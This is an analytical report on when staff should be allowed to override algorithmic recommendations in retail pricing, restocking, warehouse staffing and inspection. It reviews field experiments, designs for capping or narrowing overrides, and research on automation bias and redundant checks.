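If the new algorithm mostly prescribes roomier boxes, it will also give many packages a larger box than they need, because packers had managed with the original box about 70 per cent of the time. A warehouse would have to weigh the extra cardboard and transport against the time saved. Still, the approach treats overrides as evidence of the software's faults and leaves the packer in charge. Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) reports that the researchers wanted more decision support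 rather than full automation.

### Clearance prices at Zara

At the fashion chain Zara, managers seem to have overridden the pricing software mostly out of habit. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed seven clearance sales between 2010 and 2013. One manager per country set the sale prices, usually every week. Before Zara had the software, these managers tended to cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. They also merged groups of products at different prices, which left them with fewer prices to set.

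The software instead recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue, even if some stock went unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and can sell 80 at €50 or all 100 at €35. The software would recommend €50, which brings in €4,000 rather than €3,500, but a manager who wants to sell every coat would choose €35.

In a 2008 pilot in two countries, Zara's pricing software increased clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Zara then introduced it elsewhere, expecting managers to follow it willingly because their pay rose with the revenue they generated. But in the winter 2010 sale, managers followed only 61.0 per cent of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4 per cent where franchisees did. The software recommended a median price cut of zero, while managers made a median cut of about 20 per cent.

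The pattern of overrides fits the old way of working. In countries with Zara-owned shops, the chance of an override rose by about 0.9 percentage points for each extra week the stock was likely to last, and by 2.6 points for each extra group of products to price. In franchise countries, each extra group lowered the chance by 1.5 points, although the evidence for this is weaker. Apparently, some busy managers fell back on their old rule, while others left more of the work to the software.

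In summer 2011, Zara began showing managers their clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. This had no detectable effect on how often franchise managers followed the software's recommendations. In summer 2012, Zara added to managers' screens their own figure for the same week and product group a year earlier. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in the other countries. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the revenue figure meant little to managers until they had something to compare it with.

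The evidence for this is weaker than that from a randomised experiment. Zara changed the screens everywhere at once, so the researchers had to use the countries with Zara-owned shops as a comparison group, even though managers there saw the same changes and had helped design them. The increase was largest, at 15.3 points, among the quarter of managers who had followed the software least, while the quarter who had followed it most began to follow it less. Some of that pattern may be regression to the mean, in which people with an unusually low or high figure in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

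It is also uncertain how much the overrides cost. The pilot compared the software with the old process, so its 5.8 per cent measures the benefit of the tool, not the loss from overriding it. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* notes that managers who deviated more earned less revenue. However, countries differ in many other ways that affect sales.

### Reordering stock in shops

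Xu's *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment in which store managers departed from the software on both when to order stock and how much. They postponed orders that it recommended, rushed to order when it recommended nothing, and inflated the quantities when they did follow it. They also fell into what Xu calls the compliance trap: they ignored the software most when demand was steady and the software was accurate, and tended to comply when demand was hard to predict and their judgement would have been most useful.

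In a later paper, *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Xu and two co-authors judge similar behaviour more favourably (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025). They introduced a simple system in some shops of a chain and left the others unchanged. The system based its forecasts on a moving average of past sales. It improved service levels, a measure of how reliably goods are available, by 2.9 per cent without extra stock, and cut the time managers spent on ordering by 36.5 per cent without reducing sales or revenue.

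Managers often ordered popular items earlier than the system recommended, or in larger quantities. In interviews, they said they were anticipating increases in demand that the system hadn't yet detected. This is believable, because a moving average responds late to a heatwave or a local festival. But the experiment compared shops without the system to shops with it, all of which let managers override it. It shows that the system and the managers together did better than the managers alone, but not whether the overrides helped. The evidence on that is mostly what the managers said.

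Supermarket data show a clearer mistake. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines orders for perishable products at an upmarket European chain. Managers ordered less than the software proposed in about 15 per cent of cases when the product had been in stock all week, and in about 21 per cent when it had recently run out, even though running out is normally a reason to order more.

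The paper's explanation is censorship bias, which means treating sales as if they were demand. If a shop stocks 40 bags of salad and sells the last one at two in the afternoon, the day's sales are 40, but more customers would have bought one later. Software that allows for those lost sales might propose 60 bags, which looks excessive to a manager who remembers selling 40. The manager orders fewer and the shop runs out again. In the paper's statistical models, cutting an order increased the risk of a stockout more when the shop had recently had one. These models rely on past records rather than a randomised trial, and managers' attachment to their usual order size predicted cuts more strongly than censorship bias did. Even so, a shop can treat a recent stockout as a sign that an override may be a mistake.

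Convenience can be a good reason to override. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), van Donselaar and colleagues found that supermarket managers regularly moved automated orders from busy days to quieter ones. The paper attributes such changes to managers having incentives that don't match the system's objectives or thinking the system's advice is poor. If the software doesn't account for the labour of unpacking deliveries, a manager who spreads that labour over the week may save the firm money.

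### Discounts at Zalando

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, software sets the discount on each product and managers can override it with a deeper one. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ranked managers' proposed discounts by their likely effect on profit margins, then blocked proposals from the lower half of the ranking for a randomly chosen group of products for 15 days. Prices in that group rose by 30 per cent, revenue fell by 60 per cent and profit rose by 237 per cent. The profit increase was probably so large because these products had been making almost no profit.

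A second experiment, covering 650,000 products over 13 days, blocked overrides regardless of their ranking. Among the products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38 per cent. Profit on these products didn't change significantly overall, but blocking the overrides in the better half of the ranking reduced it. Managers know about fashion trends that are missing from the data, but they set the same discount for every country, while the software can set a different one for each.

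Both experiments were short for a business with seasonal stock. A coat that doesn't sell at the higher price this week may need a bigger discount next month, and a two-week trial doesn't measure that loss.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Decision | Who overrode | Comparison group | Outcome | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020 | Whether to remove a part from a store | Buyers | Stores where the retailer ignored overrides | Profitability | 5.77% lower with overrides, but over 23% higher for growth-stage parts |
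| Kesavan and colleagues, 2025 | Demand forecast used to set stock | Buyers | Full automation | Profit | 4.92% higher with buyers' changes |
| Sun and colleagues, 2022 | How to pack an order | Packers | Original algorithm, with overrides allowed | Packing time for targeted packages | 4.5% lower with the new algorithm |
| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023 | Clearance prices | Country managers | Countries with Zara-owned shops | Share of recommendations followed | 9.5 points higher in franchise countries after the second screen change |
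| Li and colleagues, 2025 | When and how much to reorder | Store managers | Shops without the system | Service level and ordering time | 2.9% better service, 36.5% less time |
| Huelden and colleagues, 2024 | Discounts | Category managers | Products with overrides blocked | Profit | 237% higher when blocking lower-ranked overrides, no significant change when blocking all |

Only the two auto-parts experiments and the Zalando experiments compare results with and without overrides. On average, overrides reduced profit in one auto-parts experiment and raised it in the other, and they made no clear difference at Zalando. A firm therefore can't assume that overrides will help or hurt. It has a better chance of predicting which overrides will help, because people did best where they had information that was missing from the data, as with new car parts.

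These outcomes are all measured in money, stock, time or compliance. Average profit is a sensible measure of a buyer's overrides because a gain on one part can make up for losses on nine others. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a lift supervisor's overrides, because time saved on other lifts can't make up for a crushed hand.

Rare injuries are also hard to detect in a trial. If *n* independent overrides produce no accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95 per cent confidence. If supervisors overrode a crane's warning 10,000 times without an accident, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. A site that made 50 lifts a day with the warning overridden would then average an accident about every 67 working days. The auto-parts trial, with more than 30,000 products, was large enough to measure a change in profit of a few per cent, but a safety trial of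 similar size could miss a danger that no site would accept.

The direction of an override matters for safety. If a food-plant manager holds a batch that the software would release, the batch may lose some shelf life. Releasing a batch that the software would hold may make people ill. An average over both kinds of override could look excellent because most of the batches, whether held or released, were sound.

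## Limiting, steering and enforcing overrides

A firm that loses money on some overrides can limit or steer them without forbidding them all. It can cap the number each worker makes, narrow the actions workers can choose from, or let workers set bounds on the software's output in advance. It can ask for a reason or a second person's approval. It can also enforce the software's recommendations by having the system reject overrides. A firm that enforces every recommendation has moved from decision support to full automation.

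| Restriction | What staff can still do | Overrides it mostly removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Override until the allowance runs out | Those the worker considers least valuable | The allowance runs out before a serious error |
| Narrowed choice | Pick from the actions the software rates highest | Those the software rates as poor | The right action is not on the list |
| Bound | Set a minimum or maximum in advance | Case-by-case changes within the bound | The bound goes out of date |
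| Required reason | Override after explaining why | Those not worth the time to explain | Busy staff give up useful overrides |
| Second approver | Override if a colleague agrees | Those the colleague finds unconvincing | Delay, and a colleague who lacks the first person's information |
| Enforcement | Nothing before the decision takes effect | All of them | The firm loses useful local knowledge |

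### A cap on overrides at vending machines

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested a cap on overrides in a randomised field experiment at a major Chinese vending-machine retailer. The company has more than 59,000 machines and 4,000 products, and uses software to decide how to restock the machines. The researchers assigned 553 workers to one of three policies: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or a limit of two downward overrides per machine, where a downward override means stocking less of a product than the software recommends.

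Free overrides reduced stock by 1.95 per cent but also reduced sales by 1.19 per cent. Capped overrides reduced stock by 1.28 per cent without harming sales.

For most retailers, the overrides in the first result would cost more than they saved. Suppose a machine sells £1,000 of goods a month at a 30 per cent margin and holds £500 of stock. Free overrides would cost the retailer about £3.57 a month in lost margin and reduce the machine's stock by less than £10. Financing £10 of stock costs pennies a month, so the overrides would pay only if a lot of the stock was likely to spoil.

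A cap on overrides can help only if workers would otherwise make some harmful ones. Suppose a worker would cut the stock of six products in one machine, changing monthly profit by +£5, +£3, +£1, −£2, −£4 and −£6, a total loss of £3. If the worker were limited to two cuts, choosing the best two would gain £8, while choosing two at random would lose £1 on average. So a cap reduces the average loss even if workers can't tell good overrides from bad ones, but it turns the loss into a gain only if they have some idea which are best. If all six cuts were profitable, any cap below six would reduce profit.

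Zhao and colleagues found that workers whose overrides were capped chose better products to override. They supported this with local average treatment effects, which estimate the effect of an override on products that workers override only because the policy allows it. For example, if allowing overrides changes the stock of 10 per cent of products and average sales across all products fall by 1 per cent, the overrides have cut sales of the affected products by about 10 per cent.

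The headline figures also suggest that capped workers were selective about which overrides they made. They achieved about two-thirds of the stock reduction that uncapped workers did. If they had cut overrides at random, they would probably also have caused about two-thirds of the sales loss, or roughly 0.8 per cent. However, a loss that small is hard to detect, so "without harming sales" may mean only that no loss was detected.

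The cap brought the largest gains for experienced workers, growth-stage products and "high-incentive" products, presumably those that earn the workers more. This would make sense if a cap works by making people choose, since experienced workers should be better at choosing and workers have more reason to choose well when their pay depends on it. The result for growth-stage products matches the earlier auto-parts experiment, in which buyers' overrides did best on parts new to the market.

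In a simulation, a personalised version of the policy raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 per cent, but nobody has yet tried it on real workers. The experiment also tested only one cap, so it doesn't show that two overrides per machine is better than one or five. Still, a cap is easy to try because it requires no new algorithm or extra training.

Limiting overrides may work less well where people are poor at spotting the software's worst errors. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) found that participants were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and made smaller adjustments when they did. People who behaved this way would use a small allowance of overrides on the wrong cases.

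### Spending a limited number of overrides over time

A vending-machine worker can probably compare all the products in a machine before choosing which two to cut. A warehouse manager who receives recommendations throughout a shift has a harder problem, because she has to decide whether to use an override before she sees the later recommendations.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out the best way to use *K* overrides over *T* cases. In their example, a homelessness service's default rule gives a scarce place to the most vulnerable household, but a caseworker may see that another household would benefit more. In each case, the caseworker learns how much benefit an override would bring, then either uses one or saves it for a later case.

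Let *W*(*τ*, *k*) be the expected total gain from having *k* overrides left with *τ* cases to go. Let *p* be the probability that the default is already right, so that an override would gain nothing, and let Δ be the gain when it is not. Then

*W*(*τ*, *k*) = *p* × *W*(*τ* − 1, *k*) + (1 − *p*) × E[max{*W*(*τ* − 1, *k*), Δ + *W*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)}]

where E means the average over possible values of Δ. The worker should override when

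Δ ≥ *W*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *W*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of keeping the override for later.

Suppose a manager has one override for three cases, and the gain in each is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It is easiest to work backwards:

- In the last case, saving the override is pointless, so she should use it for any gain above 0. On average she will gain 0.5.
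- In the second case, waiting is worth 0.5, so she should override only if the gain exceeds 0.5. Half the time it does, and then it averages 0.75. The other half of the time she waits and gains 0.5 on average. With two cases left, the override is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.
- In the first case, she should override only if the gain exceeds 0.625.

She gains about 0.695 on average by following these thresholds, compared with 0.5 if she always uses the override on the first case. Even someone who could see all three cases in advance would gain only 0.75 on average.

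The thresholds are lower when more overrides are available or when the software is wrong less often. With two overrides for the same three cases, the first threshold falls from 0.625 to 0.375. If there is only one override but it would gain nothing in half of the cases, the first two thresholds fall from 0.625 and 0.5 to about 0.39 and 0.25, and the third stays at 0. A manager whose software is usually right should therefore be less selective about which of its errors to correct, because she may not see another.

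Pokharel and colleagues also proved that, for many common distributions of gains, the size of the gains has no effect on how often the worker should override. If every gain becomes 1,000 times larger, so does the value of waiting, and the two effects cancel out. The shape of the distribution does matter. Workers should override early and routinely when gains are all fairly similar, but be patient when a few cases matter far more than the rest.

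For example, suppose that an override gains £1 in 99 cases out of 100 and £100 in the other. A manager with one override and two cases left should pass up a £1 gain on the first case, because the average gain from waiting is £1.99. She therefore has only a 1 per cent chance of using the override on the first case. If gains were spread evenly between £0 and £1, she would have a 50 per cent chance.

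To see how people ration overrides in practice, Pokharel and colleagues studied records from homelessness services in St Louis. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently left it and freed places, which fits the model's prediction that people override more when doing so has less of a downside. Override rates were also highest on Mondays and early in the financial year. Caseworkers may have been using up a limited allowance early, but the researchers acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. They also had to infer the default rule from past assignments, so some of the overrides they counted may not have departed from any rule the caseworkers were following.

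The model assumes that workers know exactly what each override would gain and how gains are distributed, but real managers know neither. An allowance that resets each shift could encourage them to use up spare overrides at the end, when the threshold drops to zero. This is harmless if they judge small gains correctly, but otherwise it produces a burst of changes with little value.

For safety decisions, running out of overrides is the bigger concern. A food-plant manager with three overrides a day might use them by noon and then have to release a batch she thinks is unsafe. The vending-machine cap applied only to downward overrides. A plant could likewise cap only the riskier overrides, where managers release batches that the software would hold, and let them hold as many batches as they like.

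### Narrowing the choice

Companies can cap how often people depart from the software's advice, or limit how far they depart from it by giving them a few options to choose from. Staffing software, for example, could offer a manager its two or three best plans instead of one plan to accept or reject.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind. An AI agent scores every possible action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then offers the person every action whose score is within *ε* of the best. Suppose four staffing plans score 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. If *ε* is 0.15, the manager can choose between the first two, and if it is 0.5, she can choose among the first three. Setting *ε* to 1 allows all four plans, while setting it to 0 leaves only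 the best one.

The system also adds a small random boost to every score except the best one. This makes the average result change smoothly with *ε*, so the designers don't have to test every value. Their search method splits the range from 0 to 1 in half, tries the midpoint of each half, discards any part that does clearly worse than the best, and keeps dividing what remains.

In the experiment, 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing wildfires. Each turn they chose one burning tile on a map, and the system greyed out the tiles it would not let them choose. People using the system scored about 30 per cent higher than people playing alone and more than 2 per cent higher than the AI agent alone.

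The 2 per cent improvement on the AI is small but notable, because the AI was much better than unaided people. In the earlier meta-analysis of human–AI experiments, combinations usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the wildfire game didn't have to judge when to trust the AI. The system had already removed the actions it rated as poor, and people used their own judgement on the close calls.

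It isn't clear how well this would carry over to a warehouse. Straitouri and colleagues had to observe many complete games to set *ε*, and a warehouse would probably have to treat a whole shift as one game. Fifty buildings running two shifts a day would take 160 days to produce 16,000 shifts. Narrowing the choice also removes the right action whenever the AI badly underrates it, which is most likely when the person knows something the AI doesn't. If a conveyor has just broken down and the software has no record of it, the only sensible plan may be one that the screen has greyed out. On a crane or food line, stopping should always remain an option, however low the software scores it.

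Staff can also set the limits themselves. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) analyses a design in which a person sets a minimum or maximum in advance, and the system changes the algorithm's decision only when it falls outside that limit. If a shop manager sets a minimum order of 50 bags of salad before a local festival, a recommendation of 60 goes through unchanged and one of 30 becomes 50. The manager uses what she knows about the festival without reviewing every order, but somebody has to remember to remove the minimum afterwards.

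### Reasons and second approvers

Requiring a reason for each override discourages changes that managers make out of habit or for a trivial benefit. If filling in the form takes £1 worth of a manager's time, she will override only when she expects to gain more than £1. The requirement does little to prevent confident mistakes, because a manager who wrongly believes that a change will save £50 will still fill in the form. On a busy day a manager's time is worth more, so she may also give up some useful overrides.

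The reasons staff give for overrides can later help the firm find errors in the software's data. A drop-down menu is quicker than free text but gives the firm less information, especially if hurried staff always pick the first option.

A second approver can stop confident mistakes if they can tell good overrides from bad. Suppose that out of 100 overrides, 40 gain £30 each and 60 lose £30 each, a total loss of £600. An approver who blocks 70 per cent of the bad ones and 20 per cent of the good ones leaves 18 bad and 32 good, so the firm gains £420, minus the cost of the approver's time. If the approver blocks 70 per cent of both kinds, 18 bad and 12 good remain and the firm loses £180, so it would do better to enforce the software's decisions and lose nothing.

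The second outcome is quite likely if the approver sits in an office and sees the same data as the software. The overrides based on the most private information are then the hardest to justify, because nothing on the approver's screen supports them. Someone who can walk over and look at the blocked aisle would be a better approver.

A firm might also use people's records to decide who may override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 per cent of judges in US bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. If warehouse managers differ as much, a firm could gain a lot by giving the best ones more freedom to override. But it would need a long record for each manager, since one who was right in seven of ten overrides may just have been lucky.

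Human approval can also be a check on AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in 2026. One involved inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Amazon responded by adding human checks to code changes made with AI. At the same time, it was planning to reduce people's role in staffing decisions in its warehouses.

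### Amazon's staffing software

Business Insider reported on Amazon's warehouse plans in June and July 2026, using internal documents and Slack messages. Other outlets summarised its reports, including the Chinese technology site IT之家, whose article *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) describes three tools. DOPLERS calculates staffing plans, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers between areas, and Right Link Station automatically records when support staff check in. Amazon planned to extend the tools to dozens of fulfilment and sorting centres in North America.

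Amazon's Full Facility Load Balancing software rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers who could move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Amazon's documents projected that the software could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, according to *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Amazon says these numbers are inaccurate and came from hypothetical models. They work out at about $28 an hour, which suggests that someone multiplied projected hours by a labour cost to plan a budget, and that isn't evidence that the software saves any hours.

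Managers kept overriding the recommendations. *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, in HuffPost's Spanish edition, lists several of their complaints. The software recommended removing staff after brief dips in package volume, even though the work might return minutes later. It took people from critical areas, made it harder to reassign available workers and left some with nothing to do while different systems synchronised. One supervisor said that packages had to travel around the warehouse several times as a result. Another pointed out on Slack that the software doesn't distinguish between a very large man and a small 67-year-old woman when someone has to chase packages.

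Some of these complaints point to faults that Amazon could fix. If a worker needs five minutes to move to another area and settle in, and another five to come back, moving them in response to an eight-minute dip wastes time. Software that waited longer before reacting would avoid this. Differences between workers are the kind of private information that matters for overrides, but the Slack message also shows how easily a manager's local knowledge can turn into assumptions about age and build.

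Other overrides probably served the managers' own areas more than the warehouse. IT之家 reports that some managers wanted to keep workers where they were to protect their area's productivity. Suppose moving one person would reduce the packing area's output by 60 packages an hour and raise the sorting area's by 100. The warehouse would gain 40, but a manager whose performance depends on packing would have good reason to refuse. Amazon also acknowledged in internal documents that some sites overstaffed areas, exploited loopholes and hid hours by editing time records.

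Shortly after one pilot began, a warehouse manager asked for the system to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager replied within minutes that the team would disable enforcement for now, according to the Greek business site newmoney's *Amazon*.

Amazon staff concluded in a planning document that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. The company began tracking overrides more and set "hard enforcement" and fewer manual staffing interventions as goals for 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026).

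Amazon told Business Insider that the report's central premise was wrong. A spokesperson said the company was testing the technology in only a small number of US warehouses and that managers still made the final staffing decisions, using better information from the software. Amazon also said that some of the quoted material came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations from the pilot, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. The company said it would keep adjusting the system based on tests and feedback before any wider rollout.

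The two accounts are partly compatible, since managers could have the final say in today's pilot even if Amazon plans to take it away later. But the product manager's reply implies that Amazon had already switched on some form of enforcement at one site, which is hard to reconcile with software that only provides information. The reply also suggests that managers could get the enforcement switched off quickly, at least during the pilot. In August 2026, BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* still described the stricter controls as a plan.

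None of this evidence shows whether the overrides made the warehouses faster or slower. The complaints come from selected messages by people who disliked the software, and the savings are a projection by a company that wanted to introduce it.

### When enforcement pays

Enforcing a system's recommendations blocks both harmful overrides and those based on useful local knowledge. Enforcement raises profit if the overrides lose more money than they make overall, but a firm that can predict which ones will be harmful should do better by blocking only those. Zalando did this in its first pricing experiment. A warehouse could enforce recommendations to move workers between two ordinary packing lines but let managers refuse to take anyone from a line recovering from a breakdown.

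Past behaviour can help show where to enforce orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* describes a compliance trap, so a shop could enforce orders for products with steady demand and let managers use their judgement on the rest.

Amazon staff gave another reason for enforcement, writing that they could not meaningfully measure the algorithm's accuracy without it. An override does prevent the firm from observing what would have happened if it had followed the software. But a firm can learn this by enforcing recommendations in a random sample of shifts, much as the auto-parts retailer ignored its buyers' overrides in randomly chosen stores. Enforcing them everywhere would prevent the firm from finding out whether its managers' overrides were any good.

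Enforcement may also make staff less willing to cooperate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Sele and Chugunova found that letting people adjust recommendations increased uptake but made the final decisions worse. Allowing limited overrides may therefore be a good compromise, since it gives people some control while limiting the damage they can do.

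Managers who can no longer override the software may also look for other ways to get the staffing they want, such as editing time records to hide extra hours. The firm then has no record of the decision to check, as it would with an open override, and the software receives false data about how much labour the work needs. Its next recommendation may then be too low, which gives the manager another reason to hide hours.

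## Finding the errors

A firm needs a way to find its software's mistakes, whether it lets staff override the software or enforces every recommendation. Many firms rely on a person to watch the system and step in when something looks wrong. People are poor at this when the system is usually right, and their everyday experience with it can also mislead them about how reliable it is.

### Watching a reliable system

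Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, including when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, an inspector might let a bone fragment through because the X-ray machine passed the tray. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a manager takes a packer off a busy line because the system recommended it.

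*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment that closely resembles factory inspection. In it, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others received each board after a robot arm had appeared to inspect it and mark the defects. The marks were correct for the first 240 boards, but five of the 24 defects on the last 80 were unmarked. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people checking after the robot.

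The robot's help therefore raised the miss rate on those defects from about 15 to 34 per cent, even though people seemed to search just as hard. They viewed each board by moving a small window across a blurred image, which let the researchers measure where they looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered roughly 90 per cent of each image and took about the same time. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. A food plant that monitors its inspectors by how long they spend on each tray would not notice this.

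The evidence is modest because it rests on five defects and a small group of students. The researchers found the difference statistically significant, but the test statistic they report gives a p-value of about 0.07 on a two-sided test, which narrowly misses significance.

Wrong advice can have a larger effect than missing advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The figures suggest that experience offers only partial protection, but they don't predict how many mistakes inspectors in a food plant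 would make, because the software there should be wrong much less often.

Faults are also rare in a well-run process, and people are more likely to miss rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), targets in cancer screening and airport baggage are even rarer, at well below 1 per cent.

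People searching for rare targets look at fewer objects in each image and need more evidence before they report one, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also decide more quickly that there is nothing to find. Training doesn't prevent this, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

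Better software leaves even fewer faults for a person to find among the items it passes. In the earlier X-ray example with the lower threshold, the machine rejected 619 of 10,000 trays and missed one bone fragment. Rechecking the other 9,381 trays at ten seconds each would take an inspector 26 hours, with only that fragment to find, and her attention would probably fade long before the end. In the circuit-board experiment, both groups searched a slightly smaller area as time went on, although they may have learned where defects never appeared.

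People don't always follow the software, however. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of child-welfare hotline staff who followed a risk score less often when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In the paper's own experiment, college admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random for each of 19,545 applications. Seeing the more favourable score made little difference to whether they admitted the applicant. These officers also had essays and recommendation letters, whereas an inspector who sees only an image and the machine's decision has much less information.

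To tell whether its staff are checking software properly, a firm has to look at what they do when the software is wrong. The rate of agreement alone isn't enough. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that users of RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time. Agreement that high could mean that software is excellent or that its users rarely question it.

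### When two checks miss the same faults

A plant that doubts one check may add another. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of defects and their errors are independent, the second catches 90 per cent of what the first misses, so only 1 per cent of defects get past both. Independence means that a miss by the first check doesn't change the chance of a miss by the second. If the miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the correlation between misses is *ρ*, then

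P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two checks each miss 10 per cent of errors, the probability that both miss the same error is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.3 raises this combined miss rate from 1 to 3.7 per cent. If the correlation is 1, the second check catches no errors that the first missed.

Misses can be correlated even if neither check influences the other, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose that 90 per cent of bone fragments are thick, and each check misses 2 per cent of those. The other 10 per cent are thin, and each check misses 82 per cent of those. Each check still misses 10 per cent of fragments overall, but 6.8 per cent get past both, almost all of them thin.

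Two checks on a production line may miss the same error because they rely on the same temperature probe or because the belt runs too fast for both. Two metal detectors of the same design tend to miss the same small piece of stainless steel. A metal detector followed by an X-ray machine is a better combination because the machines work on different physical principles, though both may still miss a very small fragment.

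People can also share the software's weaknesses. Sele and Chugunova's participants predicted students' maths rankings from short profiles, and the recommendations came from the same information. The participants adjusted only 60 per cent of the recommendations that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, by an average of 9.6 percentiles, compared with 64 per cent of the more accurate ones, by an average of 11.3. Overall, their changes raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

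These participants adjusted 63 per cent of all recommendations, so they weren't just accepting whatever appeared on the screen. A likelier explanation is that large errors usually came from misleading student profiles, which misled the participants too. If so, a monitor who has only the software's data will often miss its worst errors, and paying closer attention won't help much. An inspector who can open the tray has a better chance of noticing them because she can get new information. The participants were mostly students, though, and got no feedback on their accuracy.

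A first check can also make the second one worse. The supposed robot in the circuit-board experiment missed five of 96 defects (5.2 per cent). If people had missed those defects at the same rate after the robot as they did alone, about 0.8 per cent of all defects would have got past both checks. In fact, 1.8 per cent did.

Hiding the first inspector's results from the second may help keep the second inspection thorough. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared people searching images alone with pairs who searched them one after the other. When the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, Cymek found no sign that either reduced their effort. The pairs found more targets than people working alone, but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they spent less time searching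 than the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

Having two people watch the same screen together may do little to reduce automation bias. *Check the box!*, a paper on recruitment software, describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to the bias as individuals. People did better when the researchers warned them about it and encouraged them to verify the system's output.

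A second check also rejects more good food. If each check independently rejects 5 per cent of sound trays, and the plant discards any tray that fails either one, it will lose 9.75 per cent of its sound trays. To decide whether the second check is worth this loss, the plant has to know how many extra defects that check finds, and it can't work that out from the two miss rates alone.

### Why a supervisor may never learn which is better

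Supervisors also have to decide how far to trust the software in general. They can learn from its past successes and failures, but may not find out about all of them. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses what happens when only some of a supervisor's choices reveal whether the machine was right.

In their model, a supervisor faces a series of similar tasks and decides each time whether to act, for example by ordering a biopsy. She acts if her own judgement and the machine's recommendation together make it likely enough that acting is right. The machine is either more or less accurate than she is. She knows how accurate each type would be but not which type she has.

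A decision maker finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts, because only then does she see whether acting was right. If she doesn't, her opinion of the machine stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

Let *b* be the supervisor's probability that the machine is the better type, so that her odds are *b* ÷ (1 − *b*). After she acts, she updates them by Bayes' rule:

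new odds = old odds × P(advice | outcome, better machine) ÷ P(advice | outcome, worse machine)

If she doesn't act, her odds stay the same. When *b* is high, she follows the machine whenever they disagree, and when *b* is low, she follows her own judgement. At intermediate values, she acts either only when both she and the machine favour acting or when at least one does, depending on the accuracies involved.

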